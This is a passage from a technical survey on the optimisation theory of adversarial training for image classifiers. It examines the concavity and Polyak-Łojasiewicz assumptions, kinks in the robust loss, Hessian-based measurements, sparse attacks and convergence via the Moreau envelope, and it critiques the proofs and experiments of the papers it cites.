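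The penalty can change the threat a great deal. At θ = 0, the two-maxima example has the loss −0.005 + 0.005δ + δ², which reaches 1 at δ = 1 and 0.99 at δ = −1. Its upward curvature is 2, so γ = 3 is enough for strong concavity. The penalised attacker's best choice is then δ = 0.005, where the loss is about −0.005. The penalty has removed both the false maximum and the true one, and the attacker stays near the minimum of the loss. The curvature in this example is 2(1 + θ²), so γ = 3 is too small once |θ| exceeds 0.71. To guarantee strong concavity throughout training, γ must exceed the largest upward curvature at all the weights that training visits.

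The penalised loss still says something about a hard budget. For any perturbation with ½‖δ‖² ≤ ρ, the penalty is at most γρ, so

f(θ, δ) ≤ γρ + max over δ′ of [f(θ, δ′) − (γ/2)‖δ′‖²]

With γ = 3 and a budget of 1, ρ is ½ and the upper bound is 1.495, while the true robust loss is 1. One can compute this bound because the penalised problem is easy to solve.

Averaged over a dataset, the bound is tight for a different attacker, who may shift the whole data distribution as long as the average perturbation size stays within ρ. This attacker can leave robust images almost unchanged and perturb fragile ones heavily. The user chooses γ, solves the problem and then finds ρ by measuring the average size of the resulting perturbations. So the user cannot directly require protection against every perturbation of up to 8/255 per pixel.

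The paper tested the condition on an MNIST network with exponential linear units (ELUs), which resemble ReLUs but have a continuous slope. At the trained weights, the penalised loss was strongly concave for 98% of the training images. Halving the penalty, which allows larger attacks, made concavity fail for more than 10% of the images. The theorem needs concavity for every image throughout training, so 98% at the end falls slightly short. With the weaker penalty, the paper calls its method a heuristic like other methods. Consistent with this, the method matched or beat FGSM and PGD training against imperceptible attacks but did worse against large ones, especially under the ℓ∞ norm.

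Both later theorems rely on this work to support their assumption of strong concavity. Wang and colleagues cite it as a way to verify the assumption, and Zhang and colleagues suggest adding a strongly convex regulariser in δ, conceding that they need the assumption to make the analysis tractable. But the penalty makes only the penalised loss concave, while Wang and colleagues' attack uses gradient ascent on the plain cross-entropy and their FOSC uses the plain gradient. Their theorem therefore describes a different algorithm from the one they ran.

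### Cross-entropy on a ReLU network curves the wrong way

For a ReLU network, one can settle the question without an experiment. As long as no unit switches on or off, each class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If z_j is the score of class j and y the correct class, the cross-entropy is

log(Σⱼ exp(z_j)) − z_y

The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is convex, and subtracting a linear term leaves it convex. So within each linear region the loss is convex in the perturbation, but the theorem requires strong concavity.

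When the input moves in some direction, the score of each class j changes at a rate s_j. The second derivative of the loss in that direction is the variance of these rates, weighted by the network's class probabilities. With two classes at probability ½ each and rates of 1 and −1, the second derivative is +1, but the theorem requires −μ or less. A variance is never negative, and this one is zero only when all the scores change at the same rate, in which case the class probabilities and the loss stay constant. Even plain concavity therefore fails in every region where the loss depends on the input.

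The loss may bend downward at the boundaries between regions, where a unit switches, but the assumption still fails because strong concavity has to hold on every short segment, including those that stay inside one region. A smaller budget does not help, for the same reason. Wang and colleagues remark that the attack's problem becomes more concave as ε shrinks. For a ReLU network it becomes more nearly linear, which does make it easier, but their theorem does not cover near-linearity.

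Smoothness is a separate problem. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that ReLUs and max-pooling violate the exact conditions of Danskin's theorem, and present FOSC as a way to get a guarantee despite this. But their proof still uses Danskin's formula for ∇φ and assumes the smoothness it needs. They support that assumption with results showing that the loss of very wide networks is "semi-smooth", which is a weaker property.

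The loss can fail to be concave in the perturbation even without ReLUs, as in logistic regression, where it is convex. A formula still gives the worst ℓ∞ perturbation for logistic regression exactly, so strong concavity isn't necessary for an easy attack.

What logistic regression has instead is an input gradient whose signs never change. Suppose that, throughout an ℓ∞ perturbation set, each coordinate of the input gradient keeps its sign and has size at least m. The loss then has a unique maximiser, at the corner to which the signs point. FOSC adds up, over the pixels, the distance still to go times the slope, so

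‖δ̂ − δ*‖₁ ≤ FOSC/m

This bound is better than the one from strong concavity, because the distance shrinks in proportion to FOSC instead of its square root. It can hold on a ReLU network when the budget is small and the loss is nearly linear. One ImageNet result is consistent with that. At ε = 2/255, Zhang and colleagues' distributed training reached 36.02% accuracy under AutoAttack when it trained with one-step attacks and 36.04% when it trained with four-step PGD, although the one-step version was 5.7 points less accurate on unperturbed images. But on a network with thousands of pixels, some slope will usually be close to zero, which makes m close to zero too. In logistic regression, m is zero when a weight is zero, and the robust loss has its kinks at those same points.

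### Concavity without the "strongly"

Optimisation theorists have looked for weaker conditions that still allow a proof. The table shows how the number of gradient computations grows as the target gradient size s shrinks. The counts are for gradients without minibatch noise and omit logarithmic factors, and the definition of "nearly stationary" differs slightly between rows.

| Condition on the attack's problem | Gradient computations |
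|---|---|
| Strongly concave | s⁻² |
| Concave | s⁻³·⁵ |
| Polyak-Łojasiewicz, with no budget | s⁻² |
| Local Kurdyka-Łojasiewicz, exponent ½ | s⁻² |
| Local Kurdyka-Łojasiewicz, exponent ¾ | s⁻¹⁰ |

Concavity alone makes every local maximum global, but several perturbations can tie for the maximum, so φ can have kinks, as |θ| does. In *Solving a Class of Non-Convex Min-Max Games Using Iterative First Order Methods*, Nouiehed, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019) smooth the kinks by subtracting a small penalty (λ/2)‖δ − δ̄‖² from the loss, where δ̄ is any fixed perturbation in the set. The perturbation budget still applies, and because the loss is already concave, λ can be tiny. In the θδ example with δ̄ = 0, the smoothed robust loss differs from |θ| by at most λ/2.

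The drawback is that the smoothness constant grows like 1/λ. Since λ has to shrink in proportion to s, the number of weight updates rises from s⁻² to s⁻³. Each update also needs about s⁻⁰·⁵ attack steps, which brings the total to s⁻³·⁵, the best known rate when the paper appeared.

The method looks for a pair (θ, δ) at which neither the trainer nor the attacker can improve to first order. If the loss is concave in δ, the attacker's condition makes δ a maximiser, so θ is a stationary point of φ. Without concavity, such a pair can be useless. In the earlier single-ReLU example with loss max(θδ, 0)², the pair θ = 1, δ = 0 qualifies, although the robust loss is 1 at θ = 1 and 0 at θ = 0.

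ReLU networks also fail this condition, by the variance argument, and Nouiehed and colleagues do not claim otherwise. For robust training, they replaced the attacker's problem. Ten targeted attacks each push the image towards a different one of the ten labels, and the attacker then chooses a weighted mixture of the resulting losses. The mixture is linear in its weights, and therefore concave. On MNIST, their network kept 94.22% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD at ε = 0.4, against 94.11% for TRADES trained at the same ε. A PGD-trained network kept only 78.67%, but that comparison is less informative because it was trained at ε = 0.35. Even where the theory applies, it concerns the largest of the ten losses, which can be well below φ.

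They also tried the small penalty on a concave problem, training a clothing classifier to minimise the largest of three categories' losses. With minibatches, the penalty raised the average number of correct answers in the worst category from 712 to 734 out of 1,000. The standard deviation between runs was above 20, but they averaged over 50 runs, so the small gain is probably real.

### The Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition

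The Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition drops concavity and asks only that the attacker's slope be large whenever the value gap is:

½‖∇_δ f(θ, δ)‖² ≥ μ(φ(θ) − f(θ, δ)) for every δ

An attack can then stall only at a global maximum. The loss may still curve upward in places, as −(δ² + 3 sin²δ) does, and it may have many maximisers.

Ties between maximisers do no harm here, which is surprising after the failure of Corollary A.2. At any maximiser δ* for weights θ, the slope in δ is zero. If the weights move a distance h, the slope at δ* becomes at most L_δθh, so by the PL condition f(·, δ*) falls below φ by at most L_δθ²h²/(2μ). This gap is second order in h, so φ and f(·, δ*) have the same gradient at θ, and every maximiser gives the same weight gradient. Nouiehed and colleagues prove this and obtain the same rate as under strong concavity, up to a logarithmic factor. No method can do better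 in general, because ordinary nonconvex minimisation already needs s⁻² gradients.

Their definition lets the attacker choose any δ. In practice, adversarial training gives the attacker a budget, because without one the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. The argument above needs a slope of zero at the maximiser, but with a budget the maximiser is often on the boundary, where the slope is not zero. The theorem therefore does not apply to adversarial training as people practise it. It might apply to the penalised attacker, perhaps with a smaller γ than strong concavity requires.

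Nouiehed and colleagues point out that heavily over-parameterised networks satisfy the PL condition, but that result concerns the loss as a function of the weights. The attacker changes the pixels, and having more weights than data does not make the loss satisfy the condition as a function of the pixels. Their robust-training experiment does not check the condition, and the evidence from earlier sections is against it. A version adapted to a perturbation budget would require every perturbation with a FOSC of zero to be a global maximum, but PGD from different starts ends at different losses, and exact solvers find adversarial examples that PGD misses. This evidence is strong but not a disproof, because some of the PGD runs may have stopped before reaching a true local maximum.

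### The local Kurdyka-Łojasiewicz condition

Lu and Wang (2025), in *A first-order method for nonconvex–nonconcave minimax problems under a local Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz condition*, allow both a budget and false maxima. Their condition, in a version they revised in 2026, is

C(φ(θ) − f(θ, δ))^κ ≤ size of the usable input gradient

where C is a positive constant and κ is between ½ and 1. The usable gradient leaves out any part that points out of the perturbation set. If the gradient is (3, −1) and the first pixel has already reached its upper limit, only the −1 counts. With κ = ½ and no budget, this is the PL condition.

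Most importantly, the condition is local. The inequality has to hold only for perturbations whose value gap is small, at most a‖∇φ(θ)‖ᵇ for some constants a and b. (Where φ has kinks, the shortest element of its subdifferential replaces the gradient.) The region where it must hold shrinks as training approaches a stationary point. Lu and Wang illustrate this with a problem in which θ is between 1 and 2 and δ is between −1 and 1. The true maximiser is δ = 0, and there are false maxima at δ = ±1 with a value gap of θ − 1. The slope of the whole objective is also θ − 1. If the condition covers only gaps of up to half that slope, it excludes the false maxima and holds with κ = ½.

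An algorithm can use such a condition only if it stays near the true maximiser. Lu and Wang's method therefore starts from a nearly optimal perturbation, limits how far the weights move in each update, and begins each attack from the previous perturbation. They suggest choosing initial weights for which the attacker's problem is easy. Standard adversarial training does none of this. It starts each attack at a random point, and a whole epoch of updates changes the weights before the same image comes up again.

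The rate depends heavily on κ. With b = 1, making s ten times smaller requires about a hundred times as many gradients at κ = ½ and ten billion times as many at κ = ¾. Lu and Wang tested the method on randomly generated problems in which the attacker's task splits into one-dimensional pieces, so that a global solver could check the answers. The average final value gap was between 0.25 and 0.84, on objectives that had fallen by hundreds. The results are encouraging, but the tests involved no neural network, and even for these problems the value κ = ½ rests on numerical evidence.

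*A first-order method for constrained nonconvex-nonconcave minimax optimization* (Lu and Wang, 2025), a companion paper, extends the method to perturbation sets with complicated constraints. It also explains that, for fixed weights, a very broad class of functions satisfies an inequality of this kind near the maximum, each with its own constants. The difficulty is that the theorem needs one C and one κ that work for all weights.

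That uniformity fails even for logistic regression under ℓ∞ attacks. Suppose an attack sets every pixel correctly except one, whose weight w is close to zero, and leaves that pixel at the wrong end of its range. Let q be the probability that the model assigns to the wrong class. The value gap is about 2εq|w| and the usable gradient is q|w|, so the condition requires C(2εq|w|)^κ ≤ q|w|. Because κ is less than 1, the left side shrinks more slowly than the right as w approaches zero, so no positive C works for all weights. At κ = ½, each hundredfold reduction in |w| reduces the largest allowable C by a factor of ten.

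The failure reflects a general result that Lu and Wang prove: under the condition, φ can have kinks only at stationary points. The robust loss of logistic regression has a kink wherever a weight is zero. Logistic regression still converges with exact attacks, because its robust loss is convex in the weights and the subgradient argument applies.

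## How smooth is the robust loss as a function of the weights?

The robust loss φ changes continuously with the weights, but its slope can jump where the worst perturbation switches from one part of the perturbation set to another. Such jumps occur even in logistic regression with a single weight. In deep networks, gradients and curvature grow with the attacker's budget, though other causes could explain much of that growth.

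### One weight and one kink

Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, illustrate the effect with one weight θ, one input x = 1 and the loss log(1 + exp(θx)). The attacker may move x by up to ε. The worst input is 1 + ε when θ is positive and 1 − ε when θ is negative, so

φ(θ) = log(1 + exp(θ + ε|θ|))

Without an attacker, the slope of the loss at θ = 0 is ½. With an attacker, the slope jumps by ε at zero, from (1 − ε)/2 just to the left to (1 + ε)/2 just to the right.

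For ε = 0.6, the slopes are 0.2 and 0.8. Both are positive, so gradient descent passes through the kink and continues to the left, where the loss tends to zero. For ε = 1.2, the slopes are −0.1 and 1.1, so φ rises in both directions and θ = 0 is the minimum. The best model is a constant classifier, which gives both labels a probability of ½ for every input.

The change happens at ε = 1, where the attacker can move the input to zero and erase all the evidence. Liu and colleagues prove a similar result for linear classifiers with several classes: setting every weight to zero is optimal when the attack budget is large enough. The threshold in their proof depends on the weights, but a simpler argument gives one that does not. If the attacker can reach the all-zero image, every class score is zero, so with ten classes the robust loss is at least ln 10, which zero weights achieve. For pixels between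 0 and 1, an attacker with ε = 0.5 can turn all images into the same grey square, so if the ten classes are equally common, no network can do better than guessing, which gives a loss of ln 10.

### What the gradient bound allows

Suppose that f is smooth, and let L_θθ and L_θδ again limit how fast its weight gradient changes with the weights and with the perturbation. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be maximisers at θ₁ and θ₂. Changing first the weights and then the perturbation gives

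‖∇φ(θ₁) − ∇φ(θ₂)‖ ≤ L_θθ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + L_θδ‖δ₁ − δ₂‖

Two perturbations of size at most ε are at most 2ε apart, in the norm that defines the budget. Proposition 2 of Liu and colleagues therefore bounds the change in the gradient by

L_θθ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + 2εL_θδ

The second term stays the same however close θ₁ and θ₂ are, so the bound allows a jump. In the one-weight example, the weight gradient at θ = 0 is (1 + δ)/2, which changes by ½ per unit of δ. The bound therefore allows a jump of 2ε × ½ = ε there, and the actual jump is also ε. When f is smooth, φ is weakly convex, so its kinks always bend upward, as in |θ|. *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2024) uses this weak convexity.

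Theorem 2 of Liu and colleagues applies the bound to training with minibatches. For T updates at a learning rate of 1/(L_θθ√T), it limits the probability that the gradient of φ is longer than γεL_θδ. For large T and any γ of at least 2, the printed limit is 4/(γ² − 2γ + 4). The last step of the algebra is wrong, and the inequality before it gives 4/(γ − 2)², which is below 1 only when γ is above 4. At γ = 10, the limit is 6.3% instead of 4.8%. The proof also equates the average length of a minibatch gradient with the length of the full gradient, which ignores sampling noise.

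Liu and colleagues' theorem only limits how often gradients are large, so it does not support their conclusion that gradients do not vanish in adversarial training. Gradients that shrink to zero would also satisfy that limit. For example, if the attack's maximization problem is strongly concave, the theorem applies, but φ is smooth and its gradient tends to zero with exact attacks.

Gradients can persist at a kink even when the weight is close to the minimum, as they did for the hopping weight in the |θ| example. Persistent gradients therefore don't prove that training has failed.

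### When the worst perturbation moves smoothly

Proposition 2 is an upper bound, and it assumes that the worst perturbation may cross the whole set after a tiny change in the weights. If the maximiser instead moves by at most κ per unit change in the weights, the first inequality above becomes

‖∇φ(θ₁) − ∇φ(θ₂)‖ ≤ (L_θθ + κL_θδ)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖

and φ is smooth. Strong concavity is one way to guarantee such a κ, although *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* (2022), which builds on Proposition 2, concedes that strong concavity fails in practice. When f is smooth, a kink in φ requires a jump in the maximiser, and even then the weight gradients at the old and new maximisers must differ.

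Whether the maximiser jumps depends on the shape of the perturbation set. Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2024), in *Relationship Between Nonsmoothness in Adversarial Training, Constraints of Attacks, and Flatness*, attribute the nonsmoothness to the constraint on the attacker, and find that an ℓ∞ constraint can cause more of it than an ℓ2 constraint. Logistic regression with weights w shows why. Its robust loss contains ε times a norm of w, and the attack determines which norm:

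| Attack | Worst perturbation | Norm of w | Location of kinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | Length ε, parallel to w | Euclidean length | Only where all weights are zero |
| ℓ∞ | Every pixel by ε, according to the sign of its weight | Sum of absolute weights | Wherever any weight is zero |
| ℓ1 | The whole budget on the pixel with the largest absolute weight | Largest absolute weight | Wherever two weights tie for the largest |

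The worst ℓ2 perturbation turns with w and moves by at most ε/‖w‖ per unit change in the weights, so φ is smooth in any region bounded away from w = 0. The worst ℓ∞ perturbation stays fixed until a weight changes sign. The perturbation of the corresponding pixel then jumps by 2ε, and the slope of φ in that weight jumps by 2εq, where q is the probability that the model assigns to the wrong label.

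*Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis* (2022) gives the same three cases, but for ℓ1 attacks it places a kink wherever any two weights have equal size. This is too broad when there are more than two weights. At w = (3, 1, 1), the attacker keeps using the whole budget on the first pixel, so φ is smooth there. The paper also considers models that must withstand several types of attack. If training minimises the average of the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ robust losses, the objective has the kinks of both.

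A smooth robust loss can still curve sharply. In *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression*, Yamada, Kanai and colleagues (2021) prove that ℓ2 attacks sharpen the loss as a function of the weights, and that larger perturbations sharpen it more. This is partly because the curvature of the logistic loss contains the factor q(1 − q), where q is the probability the model gives to the wrong class. The factor is largest at q = ½. An attack that raises q from 0.01 to 0.2 on a correctly classified image multiplies it by about 16, even if the maximising perturbation does not switch as the weights change.

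Kanai and colleagues also report that a loss that is flatter in the input tends to be less smooth in the weights. The ℓ2 case suggests that this happens because small weights make the loss flat in the input but also let the worst perturbation turn quickly as the weights change, at a rate of up to ε/‖w‖. Adversarial training tries to make the loss flat around each image, so it may also make the loss less smooth in the weights. Performance improved when they smoothed the robust loss with EntropySGD, an optimiser that averages over nearby weights.

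### Many small kinks can look smooth

In a deep network, the worst perturbation will usually switch at different weight values for different images, so averaging the loss over images can smooth out the kinks. In logistic regression under ℓ∞ attacks, the switches happen at the same weight values for every image.

Suppose there are n images, and the robust loss on image i is |θ − aᵢ|, with the aᵢ spread evenly between −1 and 1. For large n and θ in this interval, the average loss is close to the parabola (1 + θ²)/2. The average has n kinks, but its slope jumps by only 2/n at each one. With 50,000 images, a step of length 0.01 crosses about 250 kinks and changes the loss by almost the same amount as it would change the parabola. Training depends on how smooth φ is over the length of a step, and φ can be smooth at that scale even when its kinks are closely spaced.

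The kinks still affect minibatch gradients. At θ = 0 the full gradient is zero, but the gradient on each image is +1 or −1, so a small batch gives a noisy gradient. Kinks in the robust loss on single images can therefore cause gradient variance in training, even when the average loss has no visible kink.

### Measurements on deep networks

Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with budgets from 0 to 8/255. During the first 2,000 updates, larger budgets led to smaller gradients, slower movement of the weights and a slower fall in robust training error. During the last 2,000 updates, the gradients instead grew with the budget, and were almost zero in ordinary training. MNIST networks behaved in the same way.

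The late gradients could come from weights bouncing between the two sides of a kink, but they also have a simpler explanation. The gradient of the cross-entropy is close to zero on any image that the network classifies correctly with high confidence. Ordinary training achieves this on almost all training images, but robust training at 8/255 does not. In Liu and colleagues' runs, the loss started near ln 10 for every budget but covered a smaller range under larger budgets, so it must have ended higher. They also measured minibatch gradients, which can be large even at a stationary point of a smooth function if the gradients for different images point in different directions.

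Liu and colleagues then estimated the 20 largest eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives in the weights. These eigenvalues measure the curvature in the most sharply curved directions, and they grew with the budget. To correct for differences in the scale of the loss, they divided the eigenvalues by the average loss at random weights. On CIFAR-10 this average ranged from 2.3034 to 2.3071, so the correction had little effect. Images that the network has not fitted with confidence also raise the curvature, through factors like q(1 − q).

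The Hessian is also poor at detecting kinks. The second derivative of |θ| is zero on both sides of its kink. In the example with n images, the average loss is close to a parabola, yet its second derivative is zero between kinks. Large eigenvalues show that the loss is sharp between switches of the maximiser, but not how much effective curvature the switches add.

A more direct experiment moved the weights a short distance in two opposite directions and compared the perturbations PGD found at the two ends. Along random directions, the perturbations stayed very similar and the robust error did not change. Along the top eigenvector of the Hessian, they became less similar and the robust error rose steeply. This is the paper's best evidence that abrupt changes in the attack accompany the roughness. It does not distinguish a sudden jump in the perturbation from fast continuous movement, since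 both reduce the similarity over a finite distance.

Plots of the loss along random directions may miss the directions in which the loss is roughest, which casts doubt on conclusions drawn from them. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) uses such plots to argue that interpolating the weights during training leads to a flatter region than plain PGD training does.

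Dabouei and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a smaller network on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, and cut the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 at epoch 75 of 100. After the cut, the length and variance of the gradients fell sharply in ordinary training, but in adversarial training the length grew and the variance rose steeply. Poorly fitted images alone cannot easily explain this increase. A cut in the learning rate normally lowers the training loss, and Rice and colleagues saw the robust training loss keep falling after theirs, so gradients that were long only because of poor fit should have shrunk. The increase suggests that smaller steps let the weights settle into a sharper region, though the sharpness could come from kinks or from ordinary curvature.

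As a remedy, Dabouei and colleagues shorten the gradient of any image that exceeds a length α before averaging over the batch. This limits the variance to 4α², and they report consistent gains in robust accuracy. Computing a separate gradient for each image raised the time per update from 0.60 to 5.06 seconds. They found that the length of an image's weight gradient is roughly a linear function of the length of its input gradient, which is much cheaper to compute, and used this to reduce the time to between 0.75 and 0.83 seconds. (The printed formula for the fast version takes a maximum where the exact version takes a minimum, so it would lengthen short gradients and leave long ones unchanged.)

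The shortened gradients no longer average to the gradient of φ. If one image has a gradient of 10 and nine others have −10/9, the average is zero and the weights are at a stationary point. With α = 5, the average becomes −0.5, and training moves away from that point. Shortening the gradients lowers the variance but adds a bias that more training will not remove.

### Separating the maximiser, the ReLUs and the attack

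A gradient measured during training can jump because the true maximiser switches, a ReLU switches on or off, or the attack returns a different answer. Only the first cause is specific to the robust loss. ReLU kinks also occur in ordinary training, and Liu and colleagues allow for them by adding two constants to Proposition 2, one for jumps as the weights change and one for jumps as the input changes. The bound still includes the term 2εL_θδ, so it still grows with the budget.

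Inexact attacks add jumps that φ does not have. In the earlier two-maxima example, φ is differentiable at θ = 0 with slope 2, but PGD from one random start returns a gradient of 2 or −1, depending on the start. Rerunning the attack at the same weights would reveal this noise but not a kink in φ, which appears only when the weights change. Averaging over many starts removes the noise but gives a slope of about ½ instead of 2.

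A failed attack can make the reported loss jump. At θ = 1 in the same example, the loss is 3 at one maximum and −0.01 at the other, so the reported loss can drop by 3.01 while the robust loss φ stays at 3. Because φ is continuous, a true discontinuity in a measured loss curve must come from the attack.

On MNIST at ε = 0.4, Liu and colleagues' network with a constant training budget had an average error of 8.58% under 50-step PGD but 19.58% under Square Attack. PGD therefore missed adversarial examples for at least 11% of the test images, so the landscape Liu and colleagues plotted with PGD at that budget may differ substantially from φ.

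One could separate the three causes by changing the weights slightly and computing the gradient several times. If the old perturbation is held fixed, any change in the gradient comes from ordinary curvature and ReLUs. Rerunning the attack from the same random start adds the effect of any change in the perturbation it finds, and rerunning it from different starts at fixed weights measures the noise. On small networks, an exact solver could then show whether the true maximiser had moved too. The proof of Proposition 2 splits the change in the gradient in this way, but the similarity experiment compares perturbations instead of gradients.

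### Raising the budget gradually

If large budgets make the early landscape flat and the late one sharp, it may help to start with a small budget. Liu and colleagues increased ε from zero to its target over the first half of training, following either a straight line or a cosine curve. On CIFAR-10, they also tried restarting both the learning rate and the budget schedule after epochs 100 and 150, and combining the networks saved at the end of the three periods into an ensemble. The test errors under ten-step PGD, in percent, were:

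| Network | Budget schedule | Single network | Ensemble of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | Constant | 56.22 | 54.24 |
| VGG | Linear | 56.09 | 53.03 |
| ResNet-18 | Constant | 55.00 | 48.98 |
| ResNet-18 | Linear | 53.46 | 48.60 |

The ensemble produced most of the improvement. For ResNet-18 with a constant budget, it reduced the error by 6.02 points, and adding the linear schedule reduced it by only another 0.38. Without the ensemble, the schedule reduced the error by 1.54 points for ResNet-18 but made almost no difference for VGG. Some of the ensemble's advantage may come from avoiding overfitting, since the single networks trained for 200 epochs and Rice and colleagues found that long training reduces robustness on new images.

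The schedule was more useful on MNIST at ε = 0.4, where the cosine version cut the error under Square Attack from 19.58% to 16.78%, a drop far larger than the variation between runs. It also worked over a wider range of learning rates, and warming up the learning rate instead did not have the same benefit. In the smallest networks, training with a constant budget failed, while both schedules gave competitive results. Mądry and colleagues had seen small networks collapse to predicting a single class under PGD training. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that some such networks have enough capacity but that training fails to find good weights.

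These gains support the claim about the early landscape more than the one about kinks. Once the budget reaches its target, the robust loss is the same function as in a run with a constant budget, so a schedule can lead training to a better region of that function but cannot remove its kinks.

### Sparse attacks

The robust loss is even less smooth when the attacker can change only a few pixels, but each by any amount (often called an ℓ0 constraint). The attacker then has to choose which pixels to change, and a small change in the weights can make a completely different set the best choice.

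*Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025) compares the usual training budgets on CIFAR-10. For images with 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1, the Euclidean distance between two allowed perturbations is at most 1 under its ℓ2 budget, about 3.5 under ℓ∞, 6.9 under ℓ1 and 26.8 under ℓ0. The possible jump in the gradient grows with this distance. The paper's bound has the same weakness as Proposition 2. It also includes a constant that stays positive when the budget is zero, even though a smooth network with cross-entropy then has no jumps.

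The largest Hessian eigenvalues were also higher for a network trained against changes to a single pixel than for networks trained with the usual ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets. However, the four networks were trained with different methods, and only the single-pixel one suffered catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained on one-step attacks loses its robustness to stronger ones. Some of the difference in curvature may therefore be a result of the overfitting instead of its cause.

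A network trained on one-step attacks that changed up to 20 pixels correctly classified 77.5% of unperturbed images and 90.4% of images with one-step perturbations, but 0.0% under a strong ensemble of sparse attacks. Scaling down the one-step perturbations never brought its accuracy below 69.1%. Zhong and colleagues reasonably conclude that the problem was which pixels the one-step attack changed, and not just how much it changed them.

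They then smoothed the training loss in two ways. Soft labels replace the single correct class with a set of probabilities, here an average of the network's past predictions. A mixed loss combines the loss on unperturbed images with the loss on perturbed ones. TRADES does something similar to both, since it uses the network's output on the unperturbed image as a soft label for the perturbed one. The table gives accuracy, in percent, under the strong ensemble after one-step training:

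| Training loss | Alone | With soft labels | With soft labels and random noise on the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed images only | 0.0 | 29.3 | 43.8 |
| Mixed | 2.6 | 30.3 | 39.2 |
| TRADES | 31.0 | 61.4 | 63.0 |

The best version took 50 minutes to train. With 20-step attacks, the same combination took 5 hours and 22 minutes and reached 65.5%, so smoothing provides most of the benefit of the longer attack.

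However, the results do not match the theory closely. According to Zhong and colleagues' bounds, soft labels limit how fast the loss changes, while the mixed loss limits the jumps in its gradient. If those jumps were the main obstacle, the mixed loss should have helped most. It raised accuracy by 2.6 points when used alone, but by only 1.0 point when added to soft labels. Adding it to soft labels and noise together lowered accuracy by 4.6 points.

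Improving the attack also raised the accuracy of plain TRADES from 31.0% to 55.4%. The improved one-step attack maximised the difference between the network's outputs on perturbed and unperturbed images instead of the cross-entropy. But training on perturbed images with a stronger, 20-step attack also collapsed, with very large gradients, unless the attack stopped as soon as it fooled the network.

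## What can be proved when the attack's problem is not concave?

Without concavity, adversarial training still comes close to a stationary point of the robust loss φ if the attack always comes close to the global maximum and the loss is smooth in the weights. The loss can have any shape as a function of the perturbation, including many local maxima that are not global. However, PGD cannot certify that its result is near the global maximum, and ReLU networks are not smooth in the weights.

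### A small value gap misplaces the gradient only slightly

Suppose that the loss is smooth in the weights, with the same constant L_θθ as before. Then f(θ, δ) + (L_θθ/2)‖θ‖² is convex in θ, because the added quadratic cancels any downward curvature. Taking the maximum over δ gives

φ(θ) + (L_θθ/2)‖θ‖² = max over δ of [f(θ, δ) + (L_θθ/2)‖θ‖²]

A maximum of convex functions is convex, so φ is weakly convex. The argument uses nothing about how f varies with δ.

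Now suppose the attack returns δ̂ with value gap ν at the weights θ, and let ĝ be the weight gradient there. For any other weights θ′,

φ(θ′) ≥ f(θ′, δ̂)
≥ f(θ, δ̂) + ĝ · (θ′ − θ) − (L_θθ/2)‖θ′ − θ‖²
= φ(θ) − ν + ĝ · (θ′ − θ) − (L_θθ/2)‖θ′ − θ‖²

The first line holds because φ is the maximum, the second because f is smooth in θ, and the third by the definition of ν. Except for ν and the quadratic term, the result is the inequality that defines a subgradient of a convex function. The gradient from an inexact attack is therefore an approximate subgradient of φ, with those two terms as the error.

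This is consistent with the two-maxima example, where a gap of 0.01 was enough to reverse the sign of the gradient, because the reversed gradient was the correct slope of φ on the other side of the kink, only 1/300 away. In general, when the value gap is small, the gradient that training uses is nearly correct for some nearby weights, though perhaps not for the current ones. To see this, let θ̃ minimise φ(θ′) − ĝ · (θ′ − θ) + L_θθ‖θ′ − θ‖² over θ′. Because this function is strongly convex, the inequality above gives ‖θ̃ − θ‖ ≤ √(ν/L_θθ). Setting the function's slope to zero at θ̃ shows that φ has a subgradient there within 2√(L_θθν) of ĝ.

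### Measuring stationarity with the Moreau envelope

A suitable measure of progress should therefore tolerate a small displacement of the weights. The Moreau envelope does this. For a constant λ below 1/L_θθ, it is

φ_λ(θ) = min over θ′ of [φ(θ′) + ‖θ′ − θ‖²/(2λ)]

Because φ is weakly convex, the expression in brackets is strongly convex and has a unique minimiser, θ⁺. The envelope is differentiable even where φ has a kink, and its gradient is

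∇φ_λ(θ) = (θ − θ⁺)/λ

Boţ and Böhm (2022), in *Alternating proximal-gradient steps for (stochastic) nonconvex-concave minimax problems*, give a short proof that the envelope gradient ∇φ_λ(θ) is a subgradient of φ at θ⁺, because the slope of φ there balances the slope of the quadratic. If this gradient has length s, then θ⁺ is λs away from θ and φ has a subgradient of length s there. If the gradient is zero, θ itself is stationary.

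For φ(θ) = |θ|, the envelope replaces the kink at 0 with the parabola θ²/(2λ) between −λ and λ, and equals |θ| − λ/2 elsewhere. The weight that hopped between 0.05 and −0.05 had a gradient of size 1 at every step. With λ = ½, the envelope's gradient at those two points has size 0.1, and it becomes proportionally smaller as the hops do.

### Gradient descent with an approximate oracle

*What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) proves a convergence theorem for this setting. The theorem assumes a "max-oracle", a subroutine that at every step returns a perturbation with a value gap of at most ν. Training takes an ordinary gradient step at that perturbation and, at the end, returns the weights from a randomly chosen step.

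Let G bound the length of the weight gradient, let λ = 1/(2L_θθ), and let Δ be the initial value of the envelope minus the minimum of φ. For T updates with the best constant learning rate, which is proportional to 1/√T, the theorem gives

E‖∇φ_λ(θ)‖² ≤ 4G√(L_θθΔ/T) + 4L_θθν

The proof follows the envelope from one step to the next. After an update, the old θ⁺ is still a candidate in the minimisation that defines the envelope, so

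φ_λ(θₜ₊₁) ≤ φ(θ⁺) + L_θθ‖θₜ₊₁ − θ⁺‖²

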